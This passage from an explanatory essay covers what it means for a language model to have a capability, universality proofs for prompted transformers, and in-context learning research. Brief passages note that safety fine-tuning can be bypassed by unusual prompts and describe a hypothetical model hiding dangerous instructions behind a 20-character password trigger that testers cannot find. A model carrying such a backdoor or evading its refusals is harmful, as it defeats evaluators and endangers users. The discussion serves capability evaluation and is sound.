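They treat almost everything around the weights as a background condition. The model is the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. The software that splits text into tokens, the method of picking a token from the scores, the prompt and any content filter are all background conditions. But they regard this boundary as largely a matter of convention. A feature that stays fixed in every evaluation can count as part of the model, and sufficiently complex scaffolding makes a new model.

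Because Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt as a background condition, they would compare each model under the conditions in which it does best. The same prompt may suit one model better than another. Their treatment also explains how a filter affects a capability. If a perfect filter blocks all the malware a model writes, the deployed system can't supply malware, but the model itself still can. As with the tennis player, the general ability to do something is different from the ability to do it in a particular deployment.

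Separating trying from succeeding also helps explain what different interventions do. On their account, examples in a prompt work partly by getting the model to try the intended task rather than another. Chain of thought makes the model more likely to succeed when it tries. Fine-tuning on human preferences, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests, mostly makes the model less likely to try. The capability remains, so an unusual prompt can sometimes elicit it.

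### An objection about aversion

The philosopher Keith Lehrer published a well-known objection to the conditional analysis in 1968. It concerns a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets who has a bowl of them in front of him. If he tried to take one he would succeed, since his hands work, but the aversion makes him unable to try. It seems wrong to say that he can take a sweet, yet the conditional analysis implies that he can.

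For a language model, the equivalent would be fine-tuning that worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try to write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin concede that people would then want to say that the fine-tuning had removed the ability, even though "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. They suggest a fix from later philosophical work, which requires that the model have a practically available action that would lead to success. They measure how available an action is by the probability that the model outputs text that performs it.

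The repair is more concrete for models than for people, since testers can measure a model's output probabilities. But those probabilities depend on the prompt. Before calling an action available, a tester must therefore specify which prompts count, and that is the question budgets were meant to settle.

Other philosophers define an ability as a disposition to do the thing when trying, rather than as a conditional. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that this definition has some of the same problems.

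A model can have a high success rate on the questions it attempts but attempt very few. If it attempts 10 of 1,000 questions and gets 9 right, it succeeds on 90% of its attempts but only 0.9% of the questions. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases, and a buyer would want to know both percentages.

### Success over a domain and functions inside the network

Anwar and colleagues describe two conceptions of capability that don't refer to trying. In the domain conception, a capability claim has the form f|_A ≈ g, where f is the model, g is a function that performs the task perfectly, and A is the set of inputs on which f closely matches g. For example, g might be addition of real numbers and A the integers. Unlike a test score, the claim specifies where the model can be relied on. It covers all inputs in A, including untested ones, but implies nothing about inputs outside A.

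In the internal computations conception, a capability is a function that some part of the network implements. If a group of connected units can add, the model has the capability to add, even if those units never become active in ordinary use. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) uses a formal version, in which a model has a capability if some layer carries it for every relevant input. The study found that fine-tuning could leave a capability in place behind a "wrapper" that kept it from showing. When the researchers removed the wrapper, the model again did well on its original task.

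In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) describe a case where the two conceptions lead to different conclusions about whether a model has a capability. They trained small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. The models never saw a small blue circle, so producing one meant combining a familiar size and colour in a new way. Each model received numbers describing the colour and size instead of a written prompt.

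Park and colleagues saved copies of the models during training and tried three ways of getting them to produce small blue circles. Ordinary prompting supplied the numbers for "small" and "blue". "Overprompting" exaggerated the colour, for example by moving its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). A "latent intervention" bypassed the prompt by adding or subtracting the components for particular concepts inside the network.

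Overprompting and latent interventions worked consistently in all five training runs from about 6,000 steps. With ordinary prompts, some runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Between about 6,000 and 8,000 steps, a model had the capability in the internal sense but not over the domain of ordinary prompts. It counts as prompt-reachable in that period if the budget allows exaggerated colours.

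None of the three methods produced the right image on copies of the model from before about 6,000 training steps, which is evidence that the latent intervention wasn't supplying the capability itself. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier copies. In cases where the finished model could respond to ordinary prompts, the patched copies could too, from about the point in training when the other methods started working. This suggests that the later training mostly connected the prompt to something the network could already do.

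The gap was wider in a test on photographs of celebrities. A model trained without pictures of women in hats never learned to produce them from ordinary prompts in 2 million training steps, but latent interventions produced them from around 500,000 steps. None of the reported prompts worked, so this is the clearest example of a model having a capability that it doesn't show when prompted.

The models were small, the pictures were mostly artificial, and Park and colleagues say that more work is needed on real data. A language model has no obvious equivalent of turning up the blue, because a written prompt can't be exaggerated along a numerical scale. The experiments do show that at least some generative models can compute things their prompts don't bring out, but the size of this gap in language models has to be measured separately.

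### What goes on the list

The choice of definition determines what a list of capabilities contains and whether anyone could finish it.

| Definition | What an entry records | What limits the list |
|---|---|---|
| Existential, without budgets | A task that some prompt makes possible | Almost nothing, for a model that can run any computation |
| Budgeted | A task, a success rate and three limits | Each entry, and each absence, holds only within its limits |
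| Conditional | A task the model does well when it tries | Leaves out how often the model tries |
| Domain | A task and the inputs on which the model does it | Silent about all other inputs |
| Internal | A function inside the network | Requires reading the network |

Without budgets, the argument that no list of capabilities can be complete is too easy to make. A model that can follow any program can in principle do every computable task, but so can a laptop, and people don't consider a laptop's capabilities mysterious. Setting budgets makes the argument testable, because its defenders then have to show that important tasks keep turning up within limits that testers thought they had covered.

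A budgeted list needs revising when circumstances change, even if the model's weights stay the same. If somebody publishes a useful manual, people who knew nothing about the task can put it in the prompt. Better search methods can also change an entry from "No" to "Yes". An engineer can still use the list if each entry includes its limits, just as a load rating includes a temperature range.

An internal list wouldn't go out of date so easily, since it depends only on the weights. It might also be shorter than a list of tasks. Anwar and colleagues note that a model may use the same underlying capability to do well on two seemingly different benchmarks, and a list based on test scores would count that capability twice. But a function inside the network doesn't complete a task by itself. A user would still have to know which functions a prompt can reach and combine, as in the example of the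 women in hats.

Nobody can yet list the functions inside a large language model, and Anwar and colleagues point to unsolved technical problems in the methods for finding them. They also say that prompting and fine-tuning cannot rigorously establish that a capability is absent. A tester who writes "cannot do X" is therefore usually reporting that a search for X failed, and the reader needs to know how long the tester searched and what the prompts were allowed to contain.

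## Proofs that a prompted model can run any computation

Several groups of researchers have proved that a language model with a suitable prompt can carry out any computation that a computer can. Nobody can list everything a computer might do, so nobody could list everything such a model might do. However, the proofs place few limits on the prompt and assume memory or precision that no deployed model has, so they may not settle whether a deployed model's capabilities can be listed.

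### Turing machines and universal machines

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary computing machine. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, and gives the symbol to write, the next state, and the direction the head moves. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, Turing machines can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can.

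An ordinary Turing machine does one job, while a universal one reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and simulates it. Laptops work the same way, since the stored program determines whether the hardware acts as a spreadsheet or a game. A system is computationally universal, or Turing-complete, if it can run any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory.

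A very simple system can be universal, meaning that it can run any computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that most general-purpose programming languages are Turing-complete. In 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published U15,2, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols, so its rule table has 30 entries. Several of the proofs about language models work by getting a model to imitate this machine.

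### A different transformer for each function

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer processes each token by drawing on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which scores them and takes an average weighted by the scores. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that transformers are Turing-complete without any external memory. A 2021 follow-up showed that if a one-tape Turing machine finishes a job in t steps, some transformer can do it with a chain of thought whose length is proportional to t.

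These proofs start with a function and construct a transformer to compute it. A transformer built to add numbers has different weights from one built to sort them, so the proofs do not show what a single model can do with different prompts. They also do not address training. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the result encouraging because it indicates that nothing fundamental prevents transformers from keeping track of changing values during a computation. This is a fair reply to the claim that no transformer could do so, but it is not a reason to expect this ability from the particular weights that pretraining produces.

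### One transformer and many prompts

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, fixed the weights first. They built one transformer, Γ, and proved that for every computable function φ there is a prompt π that makes Γ compute it:

```
readout( generate( π · tokenize(x) ) ) = φ(x)     for every input x
```

The input x is a string of 0s and 1s, which `tokenize` turns into tokens. `generate` is the chain of thought that Γ writes, and `readout` extracts the answer from it. The same prompt has to work for inputs of any length, so it can't be a lookup table. `tokenize` and `readout` can't compute the answer themselves, because they run only long enough to read the input and copy out the answer.

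The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two endless tapes, A and B, which hold 0s and 1s. `AL` and `AR` move the head of tape A one cell left or right, and `A0` and `A1` write a digit. `A!k` jumps to instruction k if the cell under the head holds 0, and `A?k` jumps if it holds 1. Tape B has the same six instructions, and `#` halts the machine. Blank cells also hold 0, so each input bit takes up two cells to distinguish an input of 0 from a blank. The pair 10 stands for 0, 11 for 1, and 00 for a blank.

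This program flips every bit of an input, so that 01 becomes 10:

| Number | Instruction | What it does | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `AR` | Moves to the second cell of the current bit | `AR` |
| 1 | `A?4` | If that cell holds 1, jumps to 4 | `A?+++@` |
| 2 | `A1` | Otherwise writes 1 | `A1` |
| 3 | `A?5` | Always jumps to 5, since the cell now holds 1 | `A?++@` |
| 4 | `A0` | Writes 0 | `A0` |
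| 5 | `AR` | Moves to the first cell of the next bit | `AR` |
| 6 | `A?0` | If it holds 1, another bit follows, so jumps to 0 | `A?------@` |
| 7 | `#` | Halts | `#` |

The prompt writes each jump as a distance, with one plus sign for every instruction forward or one minus sign for every instruction back. Otherwise Γ would need a separate token for every possible destination, and there is no limit to how long a program can be. With a marker at each end, the whole prompt is 24 tokens long:

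```
^ AR A?+++@ A1 A?++@ A0 AR A?------@ # $
```

For the input 01, tape A begins with 1011. The program moves to the second cell, finds 0 and writes 1. The third cell holds 1, so there is another bit and the program goes back to the start. It moves to the fourth cell, finds 1 and writes 0. The fifth cell is blank, so it halts. The tape now holds 1110, which decodes to 10. Γ's chain of thought records each of these steps, with `=` for a jump it takes and `/` for one it doesn't, and finishes with the answer:

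```
AR / A1 =++@ AR =------@ AR =+++@ A0 AR /  ...  :10$
```

Γ has no tape, so it works out the tape's contents from this record. It adds up the left and right moves to find where the head is, then looks for the most recent write at that position. If there is none, the cell holds 0. It similarly finds its place in the program by counting steps and jumps. The input is given in the same form, as a made-up record of a program that has just written x on tape A.

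Attention computes averages, but counting moves requires a sum. At position i, attention can supply two numbers, the sum divided by i + 1 and 1 divided by i + 1. Γ rescales this pair to length 1, which cancels the i + 1. Two positions with the same sum then get the same pair, so Γ can match them. The construction uses a vocabulary of 23 tokens, and its only weights are 0, ½, 1, 2 and 3. Qiu and colleagues chose these weights by hand and acknowledge that a transformer would not necessarily learn to run such programs in training.

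### Why the proof needs a chain of thought

Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that without a chain of thought, a transformer can't even compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any bit changes the answer, so the transformer has to take every bit into account. But it runs only a fixed number of layers before producing its next token, however long the string is.

A chain of thought makes parity easy. For the string 1011, the model can write the running parity after each bit, giving 1, 1, 0, 1. Each value depends only on the one before it and one new bit, so a longer string only adds more steps.

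Qiu and colleagues calculated that if a two-tape Turing machine takes t steps, Γ writes a number of tokens proportional to t. For machines with more tapes, the number is at most proportional to t log t. They also cite evidence that hard problems probably require long chains. Under a standard conjecture, a transformer limited to about log n steps on an input of length n can't always tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

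The precision Γ needs also grows, but only with the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. Γ must distinguish attention scores whose difference can shrink as fast as 1/I⁵, where I is the total number of tokens in the run. At 1,000 tokens, the difference could be about 10⁻¹⁵, which takes about 50 bits to represent. Deployed models often calculate with 16 bits or fewer.

### Getting an existing model to follow 2,027 rules

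Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, worked with a model already in use, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their proof is based on Lag systems, which the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite set of rules. At each step it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

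Suppose the string is a, b, c, d, and an asterisk on c marks the position of a Turing machine's head. A few simple rules can move the mark one place to the left. Each rule applies to the first two symbols and adds a copy of the first to the end of the string. The copy is marked if and only if the second symbol is marked.

```
a  b  c* d      reads a b,    adds a
b  c* d  a      reads b c*,   adds b*
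c* d  a  b*     reads c* d,   adds c
d  a  b* c
```

After three steps the mark is on b. The string works like a carousel, because every symbol eventually comes round to the front again.

Moving the mark to the right is much harder because information travels around in only one direction. The construction uses several extra marks that circle at different speeds. To imitate one complete step of a Turing machine with a string of n symbols, the Lag system needs 2n steps if the head moves left and n(n − 1)² + 3n if it moves right within the existing string. For 100 symbols, a left move takes 200 steps and a right move takes 980,400.

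A language model can imitate a Lag system if software repeatedly shows it the first two symbols of a long string, adds the model's output to the end, and moves along one symbol. Schuurmans and colleagues converted U15,2 into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Sixteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one, which lets the string grow. Without them, the system's memory could never exceed the size of the input, so it would not be universal.

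They wrote a system prompt containing several copies of the full rule set and gave Gemini each of the 2,027 pairs of symbols, always taking the model's most likely next token and fixing every source of randomness. Gemini produced the right output every time. Each step in any run of the universal machine is one of these 2,027 calls, so checking them all proved the result for runs of any length.

The proof is clever, but the model does little in it. The rules are in the prompt, and Gemini only has to find the matching one and copy its right-hand side. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine with the same kind of decoding. A 4-gram model is just a table of which symbol follows each group of three, with no neural network.

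### External memory

In an earlier proof, *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) gave the model a separate memory. Without one, a deterministic model with a limited window is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. If it reads only its most recent N tokens, the same N tokens must eventually recur, and from then on its output repeats forever. External memory removes this limit because the software can store any amount of text outside the window.

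Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to a memory that software could read and write. With a set of prompts as the program, the combined system simulated U15,2 exactly, without any change to the model's weights. Schuurmans and colleagues later criticised this proof because ordinary pattern-matching code handled the exchanges between the model and the memory, which meant the code did some of the computing.

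The criticism applies in a weaker form to the 2024 proof too. Something outside the model still stores the long string, repeats the rules before every call, and moves the window along. *Position* (2026) argues that this kind of context management can substantially affect what a transformer can compute. It describes a deployed system as a fixed transformer together with a particular method of managing context, so the whole system is universal rather than the transformer alone. A model that can run code with an ordinary programming tool is also part of a universal system, and proving this does not require 2,027 rules.

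### Untrained networks and programmability

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the rule set to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. Nobody else could check their first result because Google had retired the Gemini model they used, so they repeated it on a Llama 4 model with public weights. An automated search found the system prompt, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback.

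Lewandowski and colleagues then tried untrained networks, with frozen random weights and no system prompt. Instead, they trained two other networks, an encoder and a decoder, to produce a codebook that gave each symbol its own vector, or list of numbers. They wanted vectors for which the random network's response to the two symbols in any rule was closest to the vector for the correct output. Training ran for up to 20,000 rounds, though some runs succeeded after about 1,000. They tested three designs with 30 random starting points each. With vectors of 64 numbers, every run found a codebook that reproduced all 1,857 rules.

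This result is mostly due to the codebook, which supplied the information about which rules to follow, just as the system prompt did with Gemini and Llama. The network's weights were random, so they contained nothing about U15,2. The codebook's contents came from training the encoder and decoder on the complete rule set. The codebook translates only one symbol at a time, so a long computation also requires repeated decoding.

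If a random network is universal, universality can't distinguish a capable model from a useless one. Lewandowski and colleagues accept this and call the difference "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. In their view, training a model on human text doesn't increase its computational power but lets people direct that power in ordinary language. They also argue that a language model's failures at planning or logic don't show an inherent computational limit, because a suitable prompt must exist for any computable behaviour.

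This is true of the idealised system, but it doesn't help a user much. To sort complaints by department, a good trained model may need only a dozen examples, whereas Γ would need a prompt containing a complete program, including all the information about language and the departments that the program uses. A user who could write that program would be better off running it directly on a computer. Universality doesn't show whether a model's weights already contain the information a task requires or the user has to write it into the prompt.

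Calling every failure a failure of prompting also makes the claim impossible to test, since no number of failed prompts could count against it. The budgeted definition of a capability avoids this problem. Within a budget of one page of English, a good trained model has many useful capabilities and a random network has almost none. *Position* similarly recommends that theorists state resource budgets and consider whether a model could learn the behaviour.

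Engineers can still write a specification for a universal machine. A microprocessor is universal, apart from its limited memory, and its manual describes what each instruction does. Programmers can work out the rest without a list of every possible program. A language model has no equivalent of the instruction set to document, because an English sentence in a prompt has no guaranteed effect.

### What the proofs assume

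The proofs idealise the model in different ways, and some of the idealisations matter more than others.

| Assumption | Proofs that rely on it | Deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | All of them | A limited window, plus any storage the software adds |
| Exact or ever finer arithmetic | Pérez and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues | A fixed number of bits |
| Attention only to the highest-scoring tokens | Pérez and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues | Some weight on every token |
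| The most likely token at every step | Qiu and colleagues, Schuurmans and colleagues, Lewandowski and colleagues | Often a random choice among likely tokens |

The assumption about attention is probably the least serious. Real transformers use softmax, which spreads weight over every token instead of putting it all on the best match. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that these transformers can also be universal with a chain of thought. For arbitrary languages, their construction needs an extra feature that represents how far apart two tokens are.

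The limit on precision is harder to overcome. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single transformer with a fixed number of digits of precision is not Turing-complete. It fails on some simple algorithmic tasks whose inputs can be any length. The Gemini result is consistent with this, although Gemini also has fixed precision, because that result concerns a model combined with software. The software stored the string outside the model, so apart from the fixed rules, Gemini never had to handle more than two symbols at once.

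*Position* argues that if a transformer needs a longer window or more precision as its inputs grow, the proof is about a family of larger and larger systems. In its view, such results are useful for estimating resources but don't show that any fixed system is universal. By that standard, Γ would seem to count as a family too, even though its weights never change.

Still, limited memory and precision are weak objections to the claim that a model's capabilities are open-ended. A laptop also has limited memory, so it isn't strictly universal, but people can program it to do an enormous variety of things. A bigger practical problem is that models carry out individual steps unreliably.

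### How errors build up

In a long exact computation, one wrong symbol usually ruins everything after it. Suppose a model gets each step wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the other steps. Its chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but the chance of a flawless run falls quickly at other error rates too:

| Error per step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
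|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The Gemini proof avoids this problem because the model is deterministic and every step repeats a call the researchers had already checked. The problem returns if the operator lets the model choose tokens at random. It also returns if the model keeps a long record in its window, as Γ does, because then almost every step uses a context nobody has tested. With 100 symbols on the string, moving the head right once takes 980,400 steps. An even chance of completing them all without a mistake requires an error rate of at most about one in 1.4 million steps.

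Catching errors can keep them from building up this way. If the model does each step three times and takes the majority answer, an error rate of 0.1% falls to about 0.0003%, and the chance of a flawless 10,000-step run rises to 97%. This assumes the three attempts fail independently, but a model given the same prompt three times may well make the same mistake. Many tasks also tolerate mistakes (a report with one clumsy sentence is still usable), so the table applies only to exact computation.

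### Rice's theorem

Since Γ's prompts are programs, theorems about programs apply to them. The most relevant, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than of its code. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could read any prompt for Γ and report whether Γ will ever give a certain forbidden answer. For any program P, we can write a prompt that makes Γ run P privately and give the forbidden answer if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

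With no limit on resources, Γ can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each, and nothing else. Rice's theorem does not prevent us from stating this range, but it rules out a general method for working out what an arbitrary prompt will make Γ do. So no rule for predicting success before anyone tries a task can be perfect for every prompt to an idealised universal model.

The theorem is compatible with many useful methods. It is still possible to prove things about a particular prompt, and it is easy to prove that the 24-token program above always halts. A checker may also answer "don't know" in hard cases, as many tools for finding software bugs do. And a rule can be right 95% of the time on the prompts people actually write.

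It also does not apply once the prompt and the running time are limited. To check whether a prompt makes a deterministic model produce a certain text within 10,000 tokens, a tester can run the model for 10,000 tokens and read the output. If prompts can be at most 1,000 tokens long, there are finitely many of them, and the tester could in principle try them all, though there are too many to try in practice. Lewandowski and colleagues likewise distinguish undecidability from computational complexity, which limits what people can elicit in practice.

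A search can take impractically long even when the question has a definite answer. Suppose a model produces dangerous instructions only if the prompt contains a password of 20 random letters and digits, and the model stores the password only in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse. There are about 7 × 10^35 possible passwords, and a computer trying a billion of them every second would need far longer than the age of the universe. A tester would learn almost nothing from failed prompts about whether the password exists. Someone who could read the weights well enough might find the part of the network that checks for the password, even without recovering it.

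## Whether examples in a prompt teach a task or select one already known

When a model can sort complaints after seeing only a dozen examples, much of the skill must already be in its weights. Some researchers argue that nearly all of it is, and that the examples only help the model identify a task it learned in pretraining. This is called task recognition, whereas in task learning the model learns a new input-output rule from the examples.

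If prompts only select tasks, a complete list of what a model can do exists in principle as soon as pretraining ends.

### Selection by Bayes' rule

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put this idea into mathematical form. One of their prompts is:

```
Albert Einstein was German
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
Marie Curie was
```

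GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. To explain this, Xie and colleagues suppose that every pretraining document has a hidden "concept", which determines what kind of text tends to follow what. Short Wikipedia biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts text well has to infer the concept from the words so far, because the same words are followed by different text in a biography than in a football report. It can make the same inference from the prompt above, even though few real documents go from one person's nationality to another person's name.

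The model's prediction is then an average over all the concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

```
p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)
```

The weights follow Bayes' rule, so a concept gets more weight if it was common in pretraining (its prior) and if it makes the examples in the prompt likely.

Suppose a prompt contains labelled film reviews, and only two concepts could explain the labels. Ordinary sorting labels good reviews "positive" and bad ones "negative", and flipped sorting swaps the labels. Flipped sorting is rare in the training text, so the odds start at 99 to 1 against it. Suppose also that documents of either kind follow their rule 90% of the time. A good review then has a 0.9 probability of being labelled "negative" under flipped sorting and 0.1 under ordinary sorting, so each such example multiplies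 the odds of flipped sorting by 9.

| Flipped examples in the prompt | Odds for flipped sorting | Probability of flipped sorting | Probability of "negative" for the next good review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 9 : 99 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 81 : 99 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 729 : 99 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 6,561 : 99 | 98.5% | 89% |

Each example multiplies the odds of flipped sorting by nine, so three are enough to overturn a strong prior. Even if the odds start at a million to one against, seven examples make flipped sorting the more likely explanation. But if its prior is exactly zero, multiplying by nine leaves it at zero, and no number of examples will bring the model to it.

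Having many tasks to choose from doesn't slow selection much. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later analysis that drops some of the original assumptions and bounds the error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture and τ is the length of the context. Going from a thousand components to a million only doubles that bound. So a model that could only select among tasks it already knew might still be very versatile if it had learned enough of them in pretraining.

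Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows without limit, the prediction becomes as accurate as possible, provided each example carries enough evidence about its concept to outweigh the noise from the unnatural jumps between examples. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in pretraining, so it can't show that models are limited to such concepts. The evidence for that limit comes from an experiment.

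"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" reports experiments on small transformers trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When the training text came from a single concept, extra examples did not improve accuracy. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts. This is the result we would expect if examples only select among concepts the model has already learned. However, training on only five concepts does little to make a model learn anything more general than how to tell them apart, so the failure may be due more to the training text than to a limit of transformers.

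### Wrong labels that hardly matter

If examples mainly identify a task, a prompt with wrong answers should work almost as well as one with right answers, since it still shows what kind of text to expect and which labels to use. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, using six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They put 16 examples in every prompt and, in one condition, replaced the correct labels with random ones.

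Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice, and these prompts still did much better than prompts with no examples. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points in one of the two ways of running the models.

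A conventional machine-learning program would learn nothing useful from random labels. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab connects the result to the Bayesian account. The inputs, the label words and the layout are all evidence about the concept, and scrambling the pairs removes only the evidence from how inputs are matched to labels.

Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels, their models "do not learn new tasks at test time". They accept that the models learn in a broader sense, which includes adapting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the format. They also report exceptions, including a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on a set of financial news sentences.

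The tasks in the experiment were established benchmarks such as sentiment analysis, and the web is full of reviews in which the writers say outright whether they liked something. A model that can already sort reviews has little to gain from correct labels, whether or not it could have learned the task from them. The experiment therefore shows that models often don't need to learn from examples, but it is weaker evidence that they can't.

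### Separating recognition from learning

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed prompts that let a model either recognise a task it already knows or learn one from the examples, but not both. They count a model as only recognising a task if it would make the same predictions when shown the inputs and labels without being told which label goes with which input.

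| Condition | Labels in the examples | What a good score requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct, in ordinary words | Recognition, learning or both |
| Random | Ordinary words, assigned at random | Recognition |
| Abstract | A number, letter or symbol that consistently stands for each class | Learning |

The abstract prompts contained no description of the task. Models tend to associate "0" with "negative", so even a digit can be a hint. Pan and colleagues therefore drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every test question.

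The experiments tested three families of models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer. The smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples, so recognizing a task seems to need neither a large model nor a long prompt. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, small models hardly improved with more examples, while large ones improved a lot. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with these symbols as with true labels. Models improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

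This mostly reconciles the results with those of Min and colleagues, who tested mainly small models on 16 examples.

But it isn't obvious how much the large models learned. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to learn new labels for them, "7" for good and "3" for bad. Pan and colleagues concede that models may be mapping the pattern in the examples back to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

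A model can also pass the test more crudely, by copying a label from one of the examples. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked inside eight models of up to 40 billion parameters to see whether they had recognised a task. In a prompt that pairs countries with their capitals, for example, they checked whether the word "capital" became a leading candidate in the network's intermediate layers. It did, but not when they replaced the capitals with "bar" and "foo". When a model had recognised the task, a single example worked better than a written instruction, and more examples added little. When it hadn't, it tended to copy the label of the example most similar to the question, or of the first example if none was similar.

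Copying the answer from the most similar example is a poor substitute for understanding a rule, but it works on many questions, and more reliably as the prompt gets longer. This copying may account for some of the improvement with abstract labels.

Recognition and learning also seem to interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, applied the random and abstract tests to copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. In some models, one score rose while the other fell in more than half of the intervals between copies. Models in which this competition was more intense tended to end up worse at in-context learning (a correlation of −0.59). The comparison covers only about a dozen models, but it is some evidence that recognition and learning are separate abilities.

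### Labels that contradict pretraining

Flipping the labels on a prompt's examples tests whether the examples can override what a model learned about the task in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models 16 examples per class with every label reversed, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that follows the examples should score far below 50%.

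OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with normal labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. If it had followed the flipped labels perfectly, it would have scored 9.7%, so it mostly followed them. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, never scored below chance, even when all the labels were flipped.

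The same fine-tuning made it easier for models to learn meaningless labels. When Lu and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points. In Bayesian terms, the fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the model's prior for ordinary labels and made it quicker to use examples when no prior conflicted with them.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) revisited the random-label experiment in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They measured both accuracy and the probability a model gives to the correct label, at every number of examples up to the limit of the context window. The largest model they tested, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. On a news-sorting task, its average log likelihood fell by 0.80. If the logarithms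 are natural, the typical probability it gave to the correct label fell by more than half.

Several things may explain why random labels did so little damage in the tests by Min and colleagues. Accuracy can stay the same while a model becomes much less confident. Random labels also do more harm as the prompt gets longer, and the main tests used only 16 examples. Only one of the models had more than 20 billion parameters. On some tasks, the models may have been close to guessing even with correct labels, which left little room for accuracy to fall.

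Kossen and colleagues also found that when the labels in the prompt opposed a model's existing preference, performance improved for a while and then levelled off. Extra instructions helped, but no prompt they tried fully overcame this preference. The models also gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt.

Neither result fits the arithmetic in the table of flipped reviews, where each further example raises the odds by the same factor and order makes no difference. The fuller theory of Xie and colleagues is less simple, and reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of their small models by 10 to 40 points. Even so, a model that stops updating as it receives more evidence is not doing exact Bayesian inference over the tasks. People who use examples to change a model's habits risk an incomplete change that ten more examples won't fix.

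### Running a learning algorithm over the context

Other researchers think that a transformer can carry out a learning procedure as it reads the prompt. According to Lu and colleagues, Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers trained from scratch on linear regression did about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. Akyürek, von Oswald and others then showed that transformers can do this by implementing known algorithms, such as ridge regression and gradient descent.

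Gradient descent is easiest to see with a single unknown. Suppose the task is to multiply by a hidden number w, and the prompt gives two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects it by an amount that depends on the errors:

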